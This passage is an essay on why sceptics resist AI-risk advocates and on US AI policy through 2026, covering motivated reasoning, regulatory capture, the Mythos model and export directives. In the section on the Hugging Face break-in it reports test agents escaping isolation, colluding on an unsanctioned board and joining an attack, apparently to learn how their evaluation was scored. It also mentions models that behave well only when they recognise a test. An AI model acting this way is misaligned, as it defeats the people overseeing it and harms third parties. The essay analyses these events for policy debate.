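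Advocates can be wrong about why people disagree with them. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward argued in *Naive Realism in Everyday Life* (1996) that people tend to think they see the world as it is, and so expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree. When someone disagrees, they first assume the person is uninformed. If explaining doesn't help, they decide the person is lazy or irrational, and then biased by ideology or self-interest. An advocate can try all these explanations without considering that a sceptic may have understood the argument and honestly found it weak, as many of the sceptics in the eight-week debate did.

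Ross and Ward described an experiment by Elizabeth Newton that shows how hard it is to judge what other people have understood. She asked students to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict whether a listener would recognize them. The students expected listeners to identify about half the songs, but listeners identified only 3 out of 120. The students could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Someone who has thought about AI risk for years may overestimate how much a short explanation conveys, and blame the listener when it fails.

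Suspicions of bias also feed on each other. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people see those who disagree with them as biased and treat them more aggressively as a result. The targets of this aggression then see the aggressors as biased too. Knowing about motivated reasoning does not necessarily help, because people may notice it only in their opponents, as Kahan observed in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*

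People seem especially prone to exaggerate the power of money. For *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood for $15 or for free. 73% said they would for the money, and 63% said they would for free. When students predicted their peers' answers, they guessed 62% and 33%, overestimating the effect of the payment about threefold. In other studies, people overestimated how much others' opinions depended on whether their group stood to gain or lose.

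The students were describing what they would do for a small sum, and some may have flattered themselves by saying they would give blood for free. Larger interests can have larger effects, as the records of tobacco and oil companies suggest, so the blood study is a poor guide to a founder who owns billions of dollars' worth of shares. It is more relevant to the voters, academics and ordinary engineers who doubt AI risk, most of whom have little to gain from their opinion. An advocate who assumes these people are protecting their income will often be wrong, and may lose the chance to persuade them.

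### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Some sceptics suspect that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger because they want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. Others think the warnings are a way of raising money or advertising how powerful the products are.

Economists have long taken the first suspicion seriously. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models, although he also asked senators not to burden smaller companies.

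The sincerity of many advocates does not disprove the charge. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales that preachers sincerely supported. Similarly, a company could profit from a rule that worried scientists had proposed in good faith.

The companies' lobbying fits the theory less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. Anthropic now funds a group that opposes the super PAC aligned with OpenAI. If these companies expected regulation to protect them from competition, they should be on the same side. Anthropic also endorsed a 2025 California law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which does little to hold back start-ups. A company could still support weak rules to head off stricter ones, so it matters which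 rules it supports.

The charge about sales and fundraising has some support too. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Campaign groups also have an incentive to stress the danger, since donors are more likely to support a cause that seems urgent. Forecasters with no obvious stake give much lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe than leading advocates do, though they have also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

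But frightening people is a risky way to sell something. It invites lawsuits, regulation and public hostility, and can drive away employees who take the warnings seriously. Nvidia profits from AI as much as anyone, so Huang would have a reason to spread fear if it were good for sales, yet he calls the risks overblown. Some of the best-known warnings have also come from people who gave up an interest in the industry or never had one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Amodei was worried years before he had a company to promote.

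The motives could still be mixed. Amodei's early worry can't have been a sales strategy, but Anthropic can choose which dangers to emphasize, and when, with investors in mind. Kunda's account suggests that Anthropic's leaders might do this without noticing. They might sincerely conclude that the danger is grave enough to require rules for everyone, but not so grave that Anthropic should stop selling its models.

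Suspicion of a speaker can also lead people to reject a proposal they would otherwise like. During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The pedestrians had some reason for caution, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan that harmed his own country, but a plan can be good for both sides. People who think Amodei is selling something may react similarly to a slowdown he proposes, as may Chinese officials who think he is trying to hold their country back.

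## How to tell which kind of disagreement it is

Advocates often guess wrong about why people oppose them, but they can compare a guess with what an opponent actually does. Five questions are useful:

- Does the actor's position change when relevant evidence arrives?
- Did the actor say beforehand what would change its mind, and keep to it?
- Would it accept the safeguard if its rivals did, or if someone compensated it?
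- Do equally informed people with different stakes disagree?
- Will the actor bet, or make a forecast, against its stated view?

### What the answers show and how they mislead

An actor that changes its position soon after new evidence appears probably lacked information. It is harder to tell why an actor keeps its position. Suppose an advocate thinks a refusal is equally likely to come from missing information or from opposing interests. A certain demonstration would persuade 60% of actors who lack information, while 10% of those with opposing interests would change position around the same time for some other reason. If the actor changes position, the chance that it lacked information rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 31%, because one demonstration often isn't enough to persuade even an open-minded actor. The timing can also mislead, since an election or a change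 of staff in the same month could cause the change in position.

One reason to look for cruxes before an argument starts is that an actor that has named its conditions in advance can't easily ask for more evidence later. But the condition has to be specific, and someone other than the actor should judge whether the evidence meets it. DuPont's promise did not provide for this. An actor may also drop its condition, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, either because it learned that the condition was a bad one or because keeping it had begun to hurt its interests.

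If a company refuses a rule for itself but accepts the same rule for everyone, it was probably worried about competitors. If it accepts the rule in return for payment, it was worried about the cost. Only a real offer tests this, because a company can accept a hypothetical one without having to act on it. A company that hopes for payment also has a reason to refuse at first, even if it would have accepted without any. If it raises a new objection each time someone answers the last one, its stated objections were probably not the real ones.

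Comparing people who have seen the same evidence can show whether their interests affect their views. If a company's sales staff and security staff read the same test report and the two groups reach different conclusions, interests are a likely reason. But people choose jobs partly because of views they already hold, and a security engineer may understand parts of the report that a salesperson can't. Babcock and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly assigning students to sides, but researchers can't do that with governments.

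Bets can reveal beliefs that people won't state. Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, but the doubter can be paid back later if he pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 3% a year above inflation, the bet was good for him as long as he put the risk below about 27%, so taking it didn't show whether he put the risk at 0.1% or 20%. Officials rarely make bets like this, but their budgets and orders can also reveal what they believe, since a government that spends heavily to protect itself from a danger presumably thinks the danger is real.

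### American policy in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration opposed most AI safeguards. On his first day back in office, Trump repealed Joe Biden's order asking developers to evaluate their models' safety, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. David Sacks, the adviser most closely associated with this approach, announced on 26 March that he was leaving because his term as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Almost all of its first 13 members were current or former heads of big technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026).

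In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an urgent meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chair, called with leading financial executives to discuss the model.

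By early May, officials were discussing whether the government should vet new models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that companies might have to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Sacks and the White House chief of staff played this down, and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*).

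Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called it off at the last minute. He signed a lighter version without ceremony on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing.

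Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion anyway, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis and called the order's breadth unprecedented. The government had heard of ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but Anthropic considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models.

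The government lifted the order on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick also wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request.

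On 3 August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish the framework. An official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

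The Commerce Department's AI testing centre also became less open. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo. By November, some of its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### The five questions in Washington

Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, officials' statements had changed far more than the rules had. CSIS points out that most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, so the June order mainly extended existing practice to more agencies. The government's position therefore moved on some safeguards and not others. It readily accepted stronger defences for its own networks and early access to models, but it continued to reject binding rules for the industry.

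The administration has not said publicly what evidence would lead it to require more. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified threshold to decide which models the June order covers. Keeping a hacking test secret is reasonable because publishing it could help attackers, but outsiders then can't tell whether the government keeps to its own standard. The framework's definition doesn't help them either. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) summarized it as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". Lutnick's letter came closest to a public condition, but it applied to only one company.

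Officials gave fear of a rival as one reason for doing little about American companies. Sacks said in May that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. If that was his main objection, a Chinese commitment to similar safeguards should make him more willing to accept them for American labs. But he concluded that America should strengthen its own systems, which it could do without China's agreement. Nobody has offered the administration a verified Chinese commitment, so his response to one remains largely untested. The bargaining over whether reviews should last 90, 30 or 14 days is better evidence of the industry's objections. Companies that ask for a shorter review are mainly objecting to the delay, which a government could reduce by hiring more reviewers.

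Officials also appealed to liberty. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The June directive is hard to reconcile with a firm objection to compulsion, although an order about foreign access differs from a licence required of every American developer. The directive may also have had more to do with Anthropic than with AI. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this suspicion, though it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

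Officials responsible for the economy and technology worried about delaying new products, while those responsible for national security worried about a major cyberattack, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Both groups had heard about the same models, so their different stakes probably contributed to the disagreement, though security officials may also have seen classified evidence. A similar split among companies is less informative. The companies that attended the White House briefings in August accepted the secret framework, while smaller laboratories were unhappy with it, according to Fortune (2026). But the smaller laboratories had not seen the document, so they differed in information as well as stakes.

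The June order is evidence of which AI risks officials take seriously. It gave military, intelligence and civilian agencies 30 days to act on strengthening their cyber defences, and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Officials would not have done this if they thought AI's hacking abilities were just marketing. They made no comparable preparations for losing control of an AI system, which suggests that Trump was sincere when he dismissed that danger in September.

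Readers can also use independent forecasts to judge how far to trust a government's description of its own policy. In the panel survey that closed two days before the June directive, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the directive as such a restriction because the models had already been released, but the government had come much closer to one than its promise of voluntary cooperation implied.

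### Evidence, personnel or self-protection

New evidence best explains why officials' statements changed when they did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the Mythos announcement, following months in which officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security. However, one of Axios' sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by government was already being developed before Mythos, so the announcement may have sped up a change already under way.

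Sacks left only weeks before the change. His absence might have freed other officials to speak, but he kept much of his influence. A source told Axios that Sacks secured the 30-day window and the voluntary terms after others had pushed for mandatory ones (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Trump, who was not keen on the order either, cancelled the May signing after Sacks got involved. Personnel therefore explains the retreat in late May better than it explains why officials began to talk about vetting.

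Officials chose their safeguards in response to a threat to the government's own systems. The June order deals first with military and federal networks, then with hospitals, banks and utilities. A separate memorandum on military AI requires rigorous testing of the systems that national security agencies use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Early access, which was part of the safeguard, also benefited the government, because agencies wanted Mythos for their own work and the White House was looking for a way around its ban on Anthropic's products.

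These explanations are compatible. Officials had a large stake in secure networks before April, but they did not know how soon AI could threaten them. The news about Mythos changed their decisions because it concerned a loss they would bear themselves, and because the safeguard cost them little. Equally good evidence about a loss to other people, or about a danger that only an expensive safeguard could reduce, might have influenced them much less.

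### Problems that leaders can grasp

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, offers another reason why hacking moved officials more than loss of control did. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Problems fall along a spectrum between the two. He argues that leaders are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but may well allow it if they can't see the problems that remain.

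Hacking is one of the easier AI risks to understand. When a model finds a flaw in an operating system, the company that makes the system can confirm and repair it. Officials have dealt with hackers for decades and already have agencies, budgets and known adversaries. An AI system that behaves well only because it recognizes a test is much harder to grasp, since its good results look like evidence of safety. The argument that it could be dangerous also involves several steps about systems nobody has built, and sceptics in the eight-week debate distrusted arguments of that kind.

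Dai concludes that if leaders delay release only for problems they can see, safety researchers who solve those problems bring release forward and leave less time for the others. Suppose a company would need two years to make a model hard to misuse, and researchers find a way to do it in six months. The company releases the model eighteen months sooner, with any hidden problem still in it. Dai therefore thinks that making an obscure problem clear to leaders is almost as good as solving it.

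The June directive roughly fits this pattern. The government withdrew its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had satisfied its security concerns, and none of the conditions Lutnick listed was specifically about loss of control.

Some readers of Dai's post doubted that leaders stop even for problems they can see. One recalled that in 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another thought that people with the right incentives can fail to notice obvious problems. Both objections attribute to interests what Dai attributes to missing information. Dai mentions a different objection, made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on today's more visible problems may teach researchers what they need to solve the obscure ones.

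Washington's record only partly supports Dai. Officials understood the hacking danger and still refused mandatory testing, so understanding was not enough when the safeguard was burdensome. A government can also reduce the damage from hacking by repairing software, without slowing any AI company, whereas many advocates think that keeping control of superintelligence requires a slowdown. Officials may have responded to hacking partly because it was easier to understand and partly because they could address it with less effort.

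Under the full-information test, a leader who ignores an illegible problem lacks information, but a briefing may not supply it. Dai lists many such problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) and says he feels somewhat hopeless about making them all clear to the relevant people, even with the greatest plausible effort. He sees some hope in future AI advisers, though leaders would need a reason to trust them.

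### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident made part of the loss-of-control problem much easier to see. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents seem to have joined mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

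Before July, an official could say that AI agents working together against their developer's instructions existed only in theory. After that, there was a real incident with a date, a victim and an outside investigation. But the incident could not show whether a far more capable system would pursue larger aims or hide them better. An official could also treat it as an ordinary security failure and ask only for better isolation in tests.

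The August framework hardly reflected the incident. It concerned the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) and, according to Axios, contained no process for companies to publicly report accidents with unreleased models. Officials had little time to rewrite it because the June order gave them 60 days, but they had time to add to it afterwards. Congress had not passed a law on reporting such incidents, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

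The framework also excluded open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. This is odd if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Nvidia sent staff to the White House meetings, and its chief executive, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That is weak evidence that Nvidia influenced the decision. Officials might have excluded open models for the reasons Kapoor and Narayanan give, or because a voluntary American review would not reach Chinese developers.

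Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" in early August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Stronger responses came later, from outside the White House. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit can work even if nobody at the company changes their mind about the danger, because liability gives the company a larger private stake in preventing harm. A trial could also make internal documents public, as lawsuits against the tobacco companies did, but the case may take years, and OpenAI could settle it first.

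Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it relies most on regulators learning about a danger in time to act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would restrain a company that knew the risk and wanted to go ahead.

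The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, addresses several causes of refusal. It would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow, which would ease competitive pressure. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, well after the date by which Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet.

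### Matching the response to the cause

If an actor lacks information, advocates should show it evidence about the danger or safeguard it doubts. For officials who doubt that anyone could lose control of AI, the closest equivalent to Mythos might be a test in which an agency they trust catches a model evading its overseers.

An actor that fears its rivals needs a way to check what they are doing and an agreement that binds them. Even before any government wants a treaty, advocates can develop inspection methods that show whether a laboratory is keeping a promise without revealing how its models work.

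If the safeguard would cost the actor too much, advocates can offer compensation. A government could pay for small companies' safety tests, or favour tested models when it buys software. In August, some companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts, which showed what they would accept in exchange. Sometimes changing one clause is enough. Bullock considered an earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed it as written because it would override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

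The remaining actors understand the danger, need no reassurance and want something no acceptable payment could replace. Advocates can only outvote them, sue them or persuade other people to restrain them.

#### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An advocate who mistakes opposing interests for ignorance loses time, because the opponent can welcome every new study and ask for another, as the tobacco companies did for decades. More demonstrations of what AI can do may also encourage rivals to hurry. Offering a treaty to a state that expects to win the race wastes time too, because the state can negotiate for years while it builds AI.

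The opposite mistake, treating honest doubt as self-interest, can turn persuadable people into opponents, since officials who honestly doubt the risk will probably resent being accused of having been bought by the industry. If the dispute becomes partisan, a safeguard may last only as long as the party that adopted it stays in power, as Biden's executive order did. Compensating someone who only lacked information is a milder error, but it wastes money and teaches others to hold out for payment.

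The table uses invented figures to illustrate how an advocate might choose an approach when the cause of a disagreement is uncertain. Each figure is the chance that an approach gets a safeguard adopted.

| Approach | If information is missing | If interests are opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 60% | 5% |
| Political contest | 20% | 30% |

An advocate who thinks the two causes are equally likely should choose evidence, which succeeds 32.5% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a contest. A contest is better only if they put the chance of missing information below 38%. Finding out the cause first and choosing accordingly would raise their average chance of success to 45%, so some effort on the five questions is worthwhile before starting a campaign.

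If there is time to try both evidence and a hostile campaign, the order matters. Suppose the campaign halves the chance that evidence will persuade anyone afterwards. Trying evidence first and the campaign second succeeds 51% of the time on average, while the reverse order succeeds 38% of the time. This assumes that waiting does no harm. An advocate who expects a catastrophe within a year or two may not have time to try one approach after the other.

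In Washington they can pursue both at once because different people decide each one. The Commerce Department's testing centre already has agreements to examine leading companies' models, so it wouldn't need a new law to look for attempts to evade oversight. Congress would still have to decide whether a company must act on what the centre finds.
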